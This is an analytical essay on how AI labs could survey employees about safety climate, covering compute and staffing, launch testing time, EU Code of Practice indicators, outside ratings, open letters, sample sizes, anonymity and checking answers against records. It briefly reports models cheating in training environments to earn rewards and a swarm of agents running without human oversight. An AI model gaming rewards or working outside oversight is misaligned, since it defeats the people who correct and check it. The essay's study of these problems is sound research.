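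Anthropic also interrupted parts of its reinforcement learning, training in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards for completing them. Its staff had been producing these tasks, called environments, faster than the company could check them, and some let the model earn rewards by cheating. In April Anthropic froze all changes to the environments for about a month, flagged more than 10 percent of them for problems, and reinstated those only after they were fixed.

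After the July incidents, the company paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks and halted outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. These decisions delayed the company's work. But managers with little interest in safety might also have approved the April freeze, because a model that cheats is a worse product.

Employees could understand a month's freeze differently depending on their jobs. Those who built training environments had to stop adding new ones and repair the old ones. Someone in marketing who heard about it might have thought that all training had stopped, when only changes to the environments had stopped. In February Anthropic had discarded three days of training on another model after the model showed signs of cheating, and few people outside the training team would have had reason to notice.

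### Testing time and the power to delay a launch

The people who test a model know how much time they asked for and how much they got, but most other employees see only the launch date. If the testers ask for two extra weeks before executives announce that date, those employees can't tell whether executives agreed.

Many employees also use new models at work before the public can. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), part of an index of companies' safety practices, asked developers whether outside safety tests were complete before a model's broad internal deployment. One said the tests were complete, another said they came afterward, and a third said some came before. An engineer knows when she first got access to the model, but may not know whether outside testers had finished testing it.

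Companies often publish rules about what must happen before a launch. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), for example, describes the company's risk evaluations as a precondition for public release. Employees can read such a rule, but they can't tell from it whether a safety team that asked for a delay would get one.

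Employees can easily see when a company weakens its rules. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. The institute published this finding the same summer that Anthropic paused some of its training. An employee who gives more weight to the written commitment will think worse of management than one who gives more weight to the pause.

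Staff at Anthropic can also compare the company's plans with its staffing. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy, and acknowledges that many of them will need large efforts across the company. An employee asked to work on one of these goals would soon learn whether her manager had given her time for it.

### Whether anyone fixes reported problems

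Anthropic also admits that some human reviewers dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. It says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

People on the monitoring team could see this as management ignoring hazards. The owners of the environments may have dealt with many false alarms and thought the reviewers were being sensible. Anthropic's plans include making the warnings more precise, which suggests that both teams were partly right. A survey that averaged the two teams' answers could hide their disagreement.

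The table is a rough guess at who can see each cue, based on how such companies divide their work. The details would vary between companies.

| Cue | Who can probably see it | What they may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for safety teams | Safety researchers, engineers who run the clusters | Researchers may not know what other teams get |
| Safety headcount and hiring | Most employees | How much safety work people actually do |
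| Testing time before a launch | Testers, launch managers | Whether executives would have allowed more time |
| Delays for safety | Executives, the people who asked for the delay | Others may never hear of it, or hear another reason |
| Fixing reported problems | The person who reported it, the team responsible | Whether the company usually responds this way |

Safety researchers can see more of these cues than most employees can. They may also want more compute than any reasonable management would give them, as researchers in other fields do. If so, their low ratings would partly reflect that wish as well as what they know. Engineers who run the clusters have less at stake, so their answers about compute would be a useful check on the researchers' answers.

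### What employees have been asked

No frontier developer appears to have published a survey of its own safety climate, though some may run one privately. xAI has come closest to promising a published staff survey, but on a different subject. Its *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) lists, among the information the company may publish, a survey of employees' "views and projections of important future developments in AI", such as gains in capability and benchmark results.

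Such a survey would collect forecasts, and an engineer could predict next year's benchmark scores perfectly without indicating whether xAI would delay a launch for safety. xAI kept the item in the December version of its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) but dropped it from the version that took effect on June 30, 2026.

The August 2025 framework also gave safety culture as an example of what xAI might examine after a serious incident. The 2026 version still provides for such reviews but no longer includes the example. The omission is weak evidence of a change in priorities, since xAI rewrote much of the document, partly to follow European rules.

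Outsiders have surveyed people at AI labs too. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) reports how far 51 of the 92 experts invited from AI labs, universities and civil society agreed with 50 statements about what labs should do. An expert could strongly agree that labs should test models before release whether or not their own lab does so.

AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, has invited employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to take an anonymous survey. The survey aims partly to learn how employees experience the management of risk, which is closer to safety climate. AIWI plans to publish a report that won't compare or rank the companies. This gives employees less reason to flatter or punish their employer, but it also means the report won't show whether staff at one company think better of their management than staff at another.

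The employees who choose to answer AIWI, a whistleblowing organization, may also be more worried than their colleagues. An outside group would find it hard to draw a random sample without a staff list, which only the company has, and companies may not want to help. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter, apparently over a campaign that asked the company's employees about internal whistleblowing channels.

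### The European Code of Practice

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI have a reason to survey their staff. The Code is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* concerns systemic risks, which are large-scale harms from the most advanced models. The people who led the drafting expected the chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

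Signatories to the chapter agree that their management bodies will oversee whether the people responsible for systemic risks get appropriate staff, money, information and compute. To rely on the chapter's standard division of responsibility, a company must have these risks monitored by an executive who does not also run the research or products that create them. That executive would have a reason to ask for a delay and would not have a launch date to meet.

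Under a separate measure, companies should promote a "healthy risk culture". One of its example indicators is that anonymous surveys show employees are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks, know the channels for doing so and understand the company's safety framework. Another is that the company acts appropriately on internal reports.

The survey example doesn't mention resources. Its first item measures something close to psychological safety, and the other two test what employees know. If a company answered every concern politely and explained its framework well but gave its safety team a tenth of the compute it needed, its staff could truthfully give it excellent scores on all three items, even if everyone on the safety team knew about the shortage.

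A company could easily add questions about resources to the same survey, since the chapter already treats staff and compute as matters for management. But these are only examples of indicators, so a signatory might rely on others. The chapter requires companies to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports when needed to deal with systemic risks, but this requirement doesn't cover staff surveys, so outsiders may never see the results.

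### Outside ratings rely on the company's own account

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades developers in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks, and governance and accountability. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The institute sent the companies a questionnaire with 34 questions. Sixteen were about whistleblowing policies, nine about safety practices, frameworks and teams, six about outside testing before a launch, and three about internal deployments. The answers can establish whether a company has a policy, and an outside reviewer can often check them.

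The company answers the questionnaire, however, so the answers don't show how its employees judge management's priorities. In American hospitals, managers rated the safety of their units much more favorably than nurses did. Whoever completes the questionnaire for an AI developer speaks for the company and has at least as much reason as those managers to be favorable. SaferAI, a French non-profit, also rates developers' risk management, including their risk culture, but relies mainly on published documents.

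A company with a poor safety climate could therefore get a high grade. For example, it could earn credit for a detailed whistleblowing policy that employees are afraid to use. A low grade might also mislead if a company takes safety seriously but publishes little.

### Why public statements are not climate data

In July 2026, employees of the leading developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It urged the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On July 28, the public list of signers had 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, according to a copy made that day by the GitHub user akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026).

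Anthropic's chief executive signed the letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it as companies, and Axios reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording. An employee could therefore have signed because she agreed with her management, so the signatures don't show that Anthropic's employees are the most dissatisfied with theirs.

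The letter had 1,054 signers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, roughly a tenth of the 11,000 people in Olson's count. The true share was probably somewhat different, because her count includes xAI and some of the Google signers work outside Google DeepMind. Those who did not sign might have agreed with the letter but been too busy, or they might have thought it foolish, so the share of employees who agreed could be anywhere from about 10 percent to nearly 100 percent.

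Critical letters are even harder to compare, because the number of signers depends on how safe people feel signing as well as how worried they are. Suppose two companies have 1,000 employees each. At the first, 300 people think management gives safety too little, but they fear for their jobs and only 5 percent of them, or 15 people, sign a letter saying so. At the second, 100 people think so, and 30 percent of them, or 30 people, sign.

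| | Worried employees | Share of them who sign | Signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First company | 300 | 5% | 15 |
| Second company | 100 | 30% | 30 |

The second company has twice as many signers but only a third as many worried employees.

The share of signers who stay anonymous gives some indication that fear matters. In 2024, The Hill reported on a letter in which 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. Six of the 13 (46 percent) were anonymous. In akrolsmir's copy of the 2026 letter, which managers also signed, 267 of the 1,134 signers (24 percent) were anonymous. The difference could easily be due to chance, because the first letter had only 13 signers.

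Some signers of the 2026 letter commented on resources. The leader of an alignment team at Anthropic wrote that safety teams "have to sprint to prevent new risks to society every few months". A senior engineer at Google thought that AI labs were "constrained by competition to minimize their work on catastrophic risks". Both described the industry as a whole, so their comments don't show how they rate their own managers. Only 70 signers, about 6 percent, left a public comment.

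This problem is worse for resignations, since very few people resign in protest. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic with a warning about the dangers of AI. Two current employees publicly supported some of his claims. One of them, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

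This is a judgment about how dangerous the work is, which is separate from safety climate. Hubinger could believe that the risk is severe and also that his managers give safety as much priority as they can. Another employee might think the risk is small and still see management cut every test that might delay a launch.

Coxon and Hubinger had also both signed the July letter, so treating the letter, the resignation and the statement of support as independent signs of concern would count some people more than once.

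Leaks are also selective, because an employee decides what to leak and a journalist decides what to publish. A journalist would probably report a leaked memo about a safety team losing half its compute, but not one about a team keeping its compute. So even if every leaked memo were authentic, together they would make companies look worse than they are.

One person's account can still be useful evidence about a specific decision. If a departing researcher says her team had to wait weeks for chips, the company's cluster records would show whether she was right, regardless of how many colleagues agreed with her, but not whether they had also concluded that safety came second.

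## Adapting the questionnaire to AI labs

Letters, resignations and leaks come only from employees who choose to speak. A survey could reach the others too, and researchers have already written most of the questions. But the evidence behind those questions comes from places like factories, refineries and hospitals. The case for using them at an AI lab rests on five premises:

1. Employees can see how much compute, staff and time safety work gets.
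2. Members of the same team see roughly the same thing.
3. Their perception follows the real allocation.
4. Their perception affects what they do, such as whether they complete a test or raise a concern.
5. What they do reduces harm to people outside the company.

Some uses of a survey don't need all five premises. If a board only wants to know whether its safety teams are short of compute, employees need to see the allocation, agree about it and judge it correctly. A company that claims its good score makes the public safer needs all five. If the premises were independent and each had an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent.

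### Can employees see safety resourcing, and do they agree?

Employees can probably judge their own team's compute and deadlines much better than the company's, as hospital staff found it easier to judge their own unit's staffing than the whole hospital's resources. A lab could test what its employees know by asking them for a fact it can check in its records, such as how many days of safety testing the last launch had. If one team's answers ranged from 5 days to 40, the team's opinions about testing time would deserve little weight.

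Agreement among teammates is harder to predict. Zohar and Luria argue that detailed procedures leave supervisors less discretion, so groups doing routine work should have similar climates. They measured routine with statements such as "There is only one way to do my work", which few AI researchers would agree with. On this theory, a lab's teams should differ from one another more than factory crews do. The factory data support the theory only weakly. Plants with more routine work had slightly smaller differences between groups, but the correlation of −0.24 across 36 plants could easily be due to chance. Routine also had almost no relation to agreement within groups (a correlation of 0.04), so a lab's lack of routine gives little reason to expect teammates to disagree.

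Outsiders' impressions suggest that groups within a lab differ. The blogger thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, finds an unusual sense of responsibility among Anthropic's technical staff, but thinks much of the company doesn't share it. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes tensions involving "IPO hopefuls" and effective altruists, who belong to a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. A survey's team averages could show this difference if the factions work in separate teams, but will hide it if they share teams, which is one reason to report climate strength as well as level.

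Teammates might also agree for reasons unrelated to their employer. *Measuring Safety Climate in Aviation* (O'Connor, O'Dea and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 23 studies of aviation staff, one of which found that aircraft mechanics at four companies shared a professional subculture that was fairly independent of their employer. Alignment researchers at rival labs read the same papers and often know one another, so they might give similar answers wherever they work. Agreement within a safety team is therefore not enough to show that the survey measures something about the employer. Answers must also differ between teams that do similar work.

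### Do their perceptions follow the real allocation?

Nobody appears to have compared safety climate scores with a company's allocation of compute. The closest evidence is the correlation of 0.46 between factory workers' ratings of top management and an inspector's audits, but those audits did not measure spending.

Some evidence suggests that people distinguish resources from their leaders' general attitude. O'Connor and colleagues describe an analysis of 126,058 answers from US Navy aircraft mechanics, in which one group of items concerned the command's overall attention to safety and another concerned workload and the availability of resources. They criticize the statistical method, partly because the answers were so uniformly favorable, so the split is only suggestive. But it is a good reason for a lab to report a separate score for its resource items. Otherwise, a team's favorable answers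 about its managers could hide a lack of compute.

Perceptions may also lag behind decisions. Suppose executives double the safety teams' compute in January but the new chips arrive in June. In a March survey, staff would still complain about the old allocation, and by September they might take the new one for granted.

### Would perceptions affect conduct and protect outsiders?

In the pooled studies, people who perceived a better safety climate did more voluntary safety work, such as raising concerns. There are two reasons to doubt that this would fully hold in AI labs.

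Employees may stay quiet even if they trust management. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a study in which AI workers kept safety concerns to themselves for fear of damaging their reputations. "AI workers" is a broad category, so the finding may not apply to frontier labs. Still, an engineer could believe that executives want to hear about problems and stay quiet to avoid looking foolish in front of her colleagues. A lab should therefore also measure psychological safety and score it separately.

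The other is that low perceived commitment could make some employees act more carefully. A factory worker who concludes that speed comes first will probably work fast, but an alignment researcher who took the job to prevent a catastrophe may press harder for tests, or resign. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in the fall of 2026. He wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care, according to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

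Resignations can also make the score misleading. If nine people on a team of 12 rate management at 4 and three rate it at 1, the average is 3.25. If the three critics leave and their replacements give a 4, the average rises to 4.0 although management has changed nothing. The company could guard against this by giving departing employees the same questionnaire and separately reporting the change among people who took both surveys.

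The weakest premise is that safer conduct at a lab reduces harm to outsiders. Only half of the large hospital studies found a link between staff's scores and harm to patients, and there are no comparable studies of AI labs. Thorough testing of a model protects the public only if the tests cover the right dangers and executives act on the results. Staff can also miss the danger altogether, as Snorre A's favorable survey shows. And careful testing at one company doesn't stop a rival from releasing a dangerous model. A lab could reasonably use the survey to find neglected teams, but it shouldn't present a good score as evidence that its models are safe.

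### Turning published items into AI items

The table adapts eight published items. The AI versions are illustrations that nobody has tested. The item on timely feedback comes from Beus and colleagues, the one on staffing from the American hospital survey, and the rest from Zohar and Luria.

| Subject | Published item | Illustration for an AI lab | Records for checking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top management | "Provides all necessary safety equipment for workers" | Provides enough compute to run every planned safety test | Compute requested and received |
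| Top management | "Reacts quickly to solve the problem when told about safety hazards" | Reacts quickly when someone reports a dangerous model failure | Days from report to fix |
| Top management | "Considers safety when setting production speed and schedules" | Allows enough time for safety testing when it sets launch dates | Testing time requested and scheduled |
| Top management | "Gives safety personnel the power they need to do their job" | Lets the safety team delay a launch over a serious problem | Requests for delay and their outcomes |
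| Top management | "Considers a person's safety behavior when moving–promoting people" | Gives people credit for safety work when it decides promotions | Promotion rates of comparable staff |
| Direct manager | "Refuses to ignore safety rules when work falls behind schedule" | Refuses to cut planned safety tests when a launch is running late | Tests planned and completed on late launches |
| Direct manager | "My workgroup gets timely feedback on safety issues we have raised with our supervisor" | Tells us promptly what happened to the safety concerns we raised | Days from report to reply |
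| Own team | "We have enough staff to handle the workload" | We have enough people to do the safety work planned for this quarter | Positions planned and filled |

Vu and De Cieri recommend consulting workers about the wording and warn that a heavily modified questionnaire may need new tests of its reliability and validity. Consultation would be especially useful at an AI lab because "safety test" can mean different things. One engineer may think of attempts to make a model help with a cyberattack, and another of checks for rude answers. The questionnaire should define the term at the start.

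The item about late launches is the most important one if Zohar is right that people learn most from conflicts between goals. It could also be worded more factually: "Of the last three late launches you worked on, how many kept all their planned safety tests?" General goodwill is less likely to influence answers about how often something happened, and researchers could check those answers against launch records.

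A lab should ask about executives and direct managers separately, because the two may disagree. If a manager asks for another week of testing and the executives refuse, a poor rating of "management" would count against both. Zohar and Luria suggest asking frontline supervisors how they see the levels above them. At a lab, team leads hear refusals that their teams may never learn about, so they should rate the executives too, and the lab should report their answers separately.

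### The "cannot see this" answer

Every item needs a "cannot see this" option for people who don't know the answer. Suppose 12 of 100 employees can see the safety teams' compute, and they rate it 2. If the other 88 have to answer, and rate it 4 because they like the company, the average is 3.76. With the option, the result would be an average of 2.0 from the 12 employees who can judge, with 88 percent recorded as unable to.

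The percentage of people who choose "cannot see this" can be informative. If launch managers can't see whether the planned tests took place, the company has a problem even if all of them did. But people may choose that answer because it feels safer than criticizing an executive. An analyst should suspect this when half of a team chooses it for something everyone on the team must see, such as their own deadlines.

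A shorter questionnaire would get more responses but could lose the items that matter most for AI labs. Beus and colleagues offer an eight-item version of their 30-item questionnaire. Across work groups, scores on the two correlated at 0.99, partly because the eight items are among the 30. None of the eight asks directly whether there is enough time, money or equipment. The short version would rank teams on overall climate almost as well as the full one, but a lab would learn little from it about resources for safety.

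### How many people and teams?

The number of respondents a team needs depends on how much teams differ. The formula for the reliability of a team's average, rearranged to give the number of respondents k, is

k = R·(1 − ICC(1)) / ((1 − R)·ICC(1))

where R is the reliability the company wants. A common minimum is 0.70. For ratings of direct supervisors, Zohar and Luria report an ICC(1) of 0.17, which gives 0.70 × 0.83 / (0.30 × 0.17) ≈ 11.4, so a team needs 12 respondents.

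| ICC(1) | Where it comes from | Respondents needed for 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | An older questionnaire, tested by Beus and colleagues | 16 |
| 0.17 | Ratings of supervisors, as Zohar and Luria report it | 12 |
| 0.22 | The 30-item questionnaire by Beus and colleagues | 9 |
| 0.29 | Ratings of supervisors, recalculated | 6 |

The recalculation is necessary because Zohar and Luria's published ICC(1) of 0.17 is inconsistent with the reliability of 0.80 they report for group averages. With about ten people per group, an ICC(1) of 0.17 would give a reliability of only about 0.67, and a reliability of 0.80 would require an ICC(1) of about 0.29. If the ICC(1) is about 0.29, six respondents per team would be enough. A lab can calculate its own ICC(1) after the first survey, but until then 12 respondents per team is the more cautious choice.

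Many safety teams are probably smaller than that. With six respondents and an ICC(1) of 0.17, a team's average has a reliability of only 0.55. According to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the business intelligence firm Glass.ai based its estimate of 373 safety staff at four labs on LinkedIn profiles, company websites and other public sources, and attributed 119 of them to Anthropic. If 80 percent of those 119 answered, they could make up at most seven teams of 12 respondents. Anthropic objects that the figure "materially understates" how many people work on reducing risks, so there could be more teams.

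Comparing whole companies is much harder, because there are so few of them. For a correlation across n companies to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level, it must exceed

r = t / √(t² + n − 2)

With six companies, the critical value of t is 2.78, so a correlation must be stronger than 0.81 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level. In the pooled injury studies, the correlation between perceived management commitment and later injuries was only −0.30. Even if the relationship were just as strong at AI labs, a comparison of six companies would almost certainly fail to detect it, and a correlation that did reach significance would probably be an overestimate.

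Teams are a better unit of comparison. With 30 teams, the threshold for statistical significance falls to 0.36, and with 60 it falls to 0.25. A lab would need about 52 teams to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.38, which is the correlation between supervisors' ratings and observed behavior in the factories Zohar and Luria studied. A small lab may not have that many teams, but several labs could pool their data and compare each team with the average for its own company. O'Connor and colleagues recommend pooling for aviation and point out that rival offshore oil companies have already cooperated in this way.

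Asking the same six people four times is less reliable than asking 24 people once, because someone who rates everything harshly will probably do so every time. But her harshness mostly cancels out when the company compares the team's new score with its old one, so repeating the survey helps to measure change. Suppose one team loses half its compute and its score falls from 3.6 to 3.0, while the scores of similar teams fall from 3.7 to 3.6. The team's score fell by 0.5 more than theirs, which is reasonable evidence that people noticed the cut, especially if the same thing happens to other teams that lose compute.

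The questionnaires may not detect change well. Vu and De Cieri note that researchers had tested most of the 18 satisfactory ones at a single point in time. If a lab's scores don't move after a large increase in compute, perhaps nobody noticed the increase, or perhaps the items are not sensitive enough.

### Getting honest answers

Small teams make anonymity difficult. Even if the company never publishes a small team's average, a reader may be able to calculate it from the averages of larger groups. Suppose a department of 20 people averages 3.5, and the larger of its two teams, with 16 people, averages 3.9. The other four people must then average (20 × 3.5 − 16 × 3.9) / 4 = 1.9, and their manager can probably guess who was unhappiest. A minimum of 12 respondents for each published figure would exclude unreliable averages, but it would protect anonymity only if it also applied to groups whose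 averages a reader can find by subtraction. The simplest remedy is to merge small teams that do similar work before calculating any averages.

Questions about age, sex or years at the company can also identify people. One of the companies that Beus and colleagues surveyed did not permit questions on age and sex. A lab could leave out most of these questions and ask only what kind of work the person does and whether they manage others.

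A factory researcher can collect paper forms by hand, but an AI lab would almost certainly use an online survey. Its employees know better than most people how easily an employer can log who clicked on what. The format itself may not matter much, since 2,180 Navy mechanics in one of the studies reviewed by O'Connor and colleagues gave similar scores on paper and on the internet. But AI engineers may have different worries from Navy mechanics. The lab could use an outside website, with no individual links, that people can open on their own devices during working hours.

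Fear also affects who responds. Vu and De Cieri describe a paradox in which the workplaces where people fear a survey are probably the ones that most need it. If 90 percent of product engineers respond but only 40 percent of the safety team does, the safety team's average may leave out its most worried members. The company should therefore report response rates by team and look into why any are low.

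Employees bound by confidentiality agreements may not know whether they are allowed to tell an outsider that their team lacked compute. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) mentions reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Nothing suggests that a survey was involved, but such news could make people cautious about answering one. The company should state in writing that taking part does not breach any agreement. The questionnaire should also avoid asking for secrets. It can safely ask whether the planned tests had enough compute, but should not ask for the number of chips. Recommendations published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website on the EU's AI Act, call for a whistleblowing channel with anonymous communication and clear rules on trade secrets. A survey that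 allows written comments needs similar rules.

An outside organization should run the survey and keep the raw answers. A consulting firm that wants to be hired again still has a reason to avoid embarrassing the executives, so the board could hire the firm instead of the executives doing so, on a contract that covers several surveys and that the company cannot end because of the results. The questions should also be public, so that outsiders can tell whether the company has dropped a question that produced bad scores.

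Managers will have other reasons to want good scores. In 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave xAI 50 percent for risk culture and cited the employee survey in the company's framework, although that survey was meant to collect forecasts about AI. A company can therefore earn credit for promising a survey that doesn't measure safety climate. Once ratings or bonuses depend on the score, managers may hint to their teams that a bad one would hurt everybody.

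Employees who own shares also have a financial reason to answer generously, because bad results in a published survey might lower the share price. Nolan reports that Anthropic is now a public company worth $1 trillion. The company could publish the method, the response rate and what it changed as a result, and give the full scores only to the board and a regulator. This would make the survey less useful to the public but probably more accurate. The company should certainly not tie managers' pay to the scores.

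Safety staff have the opposite incentive, because low ratings for resources could win them a larger budget. The best defense is to ask about events more than needs. Nearly every research team could truthfully say "We need more compute", whereas "We dropped a planned safety test last quarter because we lacked compute" can be checked against a record of planned tests. Teams must register these tests in advance, and someone outside the team must approve the list, or a team could list far more tests than it meant to run. The survey should also take place well away from budget decisions.

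Finally, some people will answer without reading the questions. O'Connor and colleagues report that researchers analyzing 110,014 responses to a 61-item Navy survey kept only those known to have taken more than ten minutes, which left about 23,000. They excluded many of the others because the Navy had not recorded completion times before 2006, so the share of careless answers is unknown. A lab could record how long each response took without recording who gave it, and include one or two absurd items to check whether people are reading.

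### Checking answers against records

AI labs should be able to check their surveys unusually well because computers record so much of the work. They could adapt an approach recommended for aviation. American commercial aviation had about 0.2 accidents per 100,000 flight hours in the 2000s, too few to validate a survey, so O'Connor and colleagues recommend comparing scores with voluntary safety reports and with data from flight recorders, which show when a crew departed from standard procedures. Only four of 23 studies of aviation surveys had compared scores with any measure of safety performance. Just one of those four, which covered three companies at a Spanish airport, found that the scores agreed with experts' ratings of safety.

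A lab could compare its survey results with three kinds of records. Cluster logs show how much of the requested compute each safety test received and how long the test waited. Personnel records show how many safety positions the company approved, filled and cut. Launch records show which planned tests the team completed before release and who approved any exceptions.

Outsiders can do little of this alone. Mint reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said Glass.ai's estimates of their safety staff were too low, but declined to provide other figures. An auditor would need access to internal records. Some of these should already exist, because companies that sign the EU's code must keep detailed records of their safety and risk management for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The records may not be broken down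 by team, so a lab that plans a survey should arrange for that breakdown beforehand.

The auditor should write down predictions before seeing the scores. For example, teams that received a smaller share of the compute they requested should give lower ratings on the compute item, and that share should be less closely related to ratings on an unrelated item, such as whether the company sets pay fairly. If ratings on the compute item follow ratings on the pay item more closely than they follow the compute allocations in the cluster logs, the survey is mostly measuring whether people like the company.

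The records should cover the six months before and the six months after the survey. A link between survey answers and earlier records would show that employees noticed what happened, and a link with later records would show that their perceptions can serve as a warning. Tests that a team skipped after the survey are the most useful outcome, because the survey is supposed to predict that kind of conduct.

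Counts of reported problems need more care. A team that reports 30 model failures may have a worse model than a team that reports five, or it may have a better safety climate. In a study of 147 Navy squadrons reviewed by O'Connor and colleagues, squadrons that had minor or moderately severe accidents even scored slightly higher on safety climate afterward. The original researchers suggested that leaders respond to accidents by investing in safety. O'Connor and colleagues doubt this and note that climate could just as well get worse if nobody dealt with the causes. The time a lab takes to fix a reported failure is easier to interpret than the number of reports.

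When the survey conflicts with the records, the survey may still be right. For example, the logs might show that a team received all the compute it requested, yet its members rate compute a 2. They may have requested only what they expected to get. An interviewer could find this out in an afternoon, so the largest discrepancies are worth following up in person.

### When AI agents do more of the work

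Safety climate affects harm through what people do. As AI agents write more of a lab's code and run more of its experiments and tests, safety climate has fewer human decisions to influence.

An example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 1,000 decisions a month matter for safety, 10 percent of them go wrong, and a good climate halves people's mistakes but does not affect those of AI agents.

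| Decisions made by agents | Mistakes with a poor climate | Mistakes with a good climate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Half | 100 | 75 | 25% |
| 80 percent | 100 | 90 | 10% |

The table counts all decisions equally, so it probably understates how much people still matter. Employees decide what agents may access, which tests count, and whether to investigate a warning. For example, each of the Anthropic reviewers who dismissed warnings about flawed training environments could affect far more of a model's training than an engineer who writes a single environment. A manager's attitude to spending time on warnings could therefore matter more as the work becomes more automated.

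Employees will also see less of what the questionnaire asks them about. According to People Matters, Robinson cited an incident in which a "swarm" of OpenAI agents operated without human oversight. Employees cannot report from experience that a safety step was skipped if no person was present. We should expect more people to answer "cannot see this", and more to answer confidently after seeing only an agent's summary of its work.

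A lab could adapt the questionnaire by asking about the supervision of AI agents. Two possible items are "We have enough time to check what AI agents have done before we use it" and "My manager supports stopping an agent's work when we don't understand it". Both describe conflicts between safety and speed, in line with Zohar's theory. The lab can check the answers against records of how long reviewers spent and how often they stopped a run.

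A staff survey does not cover the work that AI agents do, and giving the agents the questionnaire would not fill that gap. A model's answers depend on its training and on the wording of the question, so a favorable answer could be one the company trained it to give. Logs of what the agents did are better evidence. As agents do more of the work, a lab should rely more on those logs, and should use the survey more to learn whether the people who read them have the time and authority to act.
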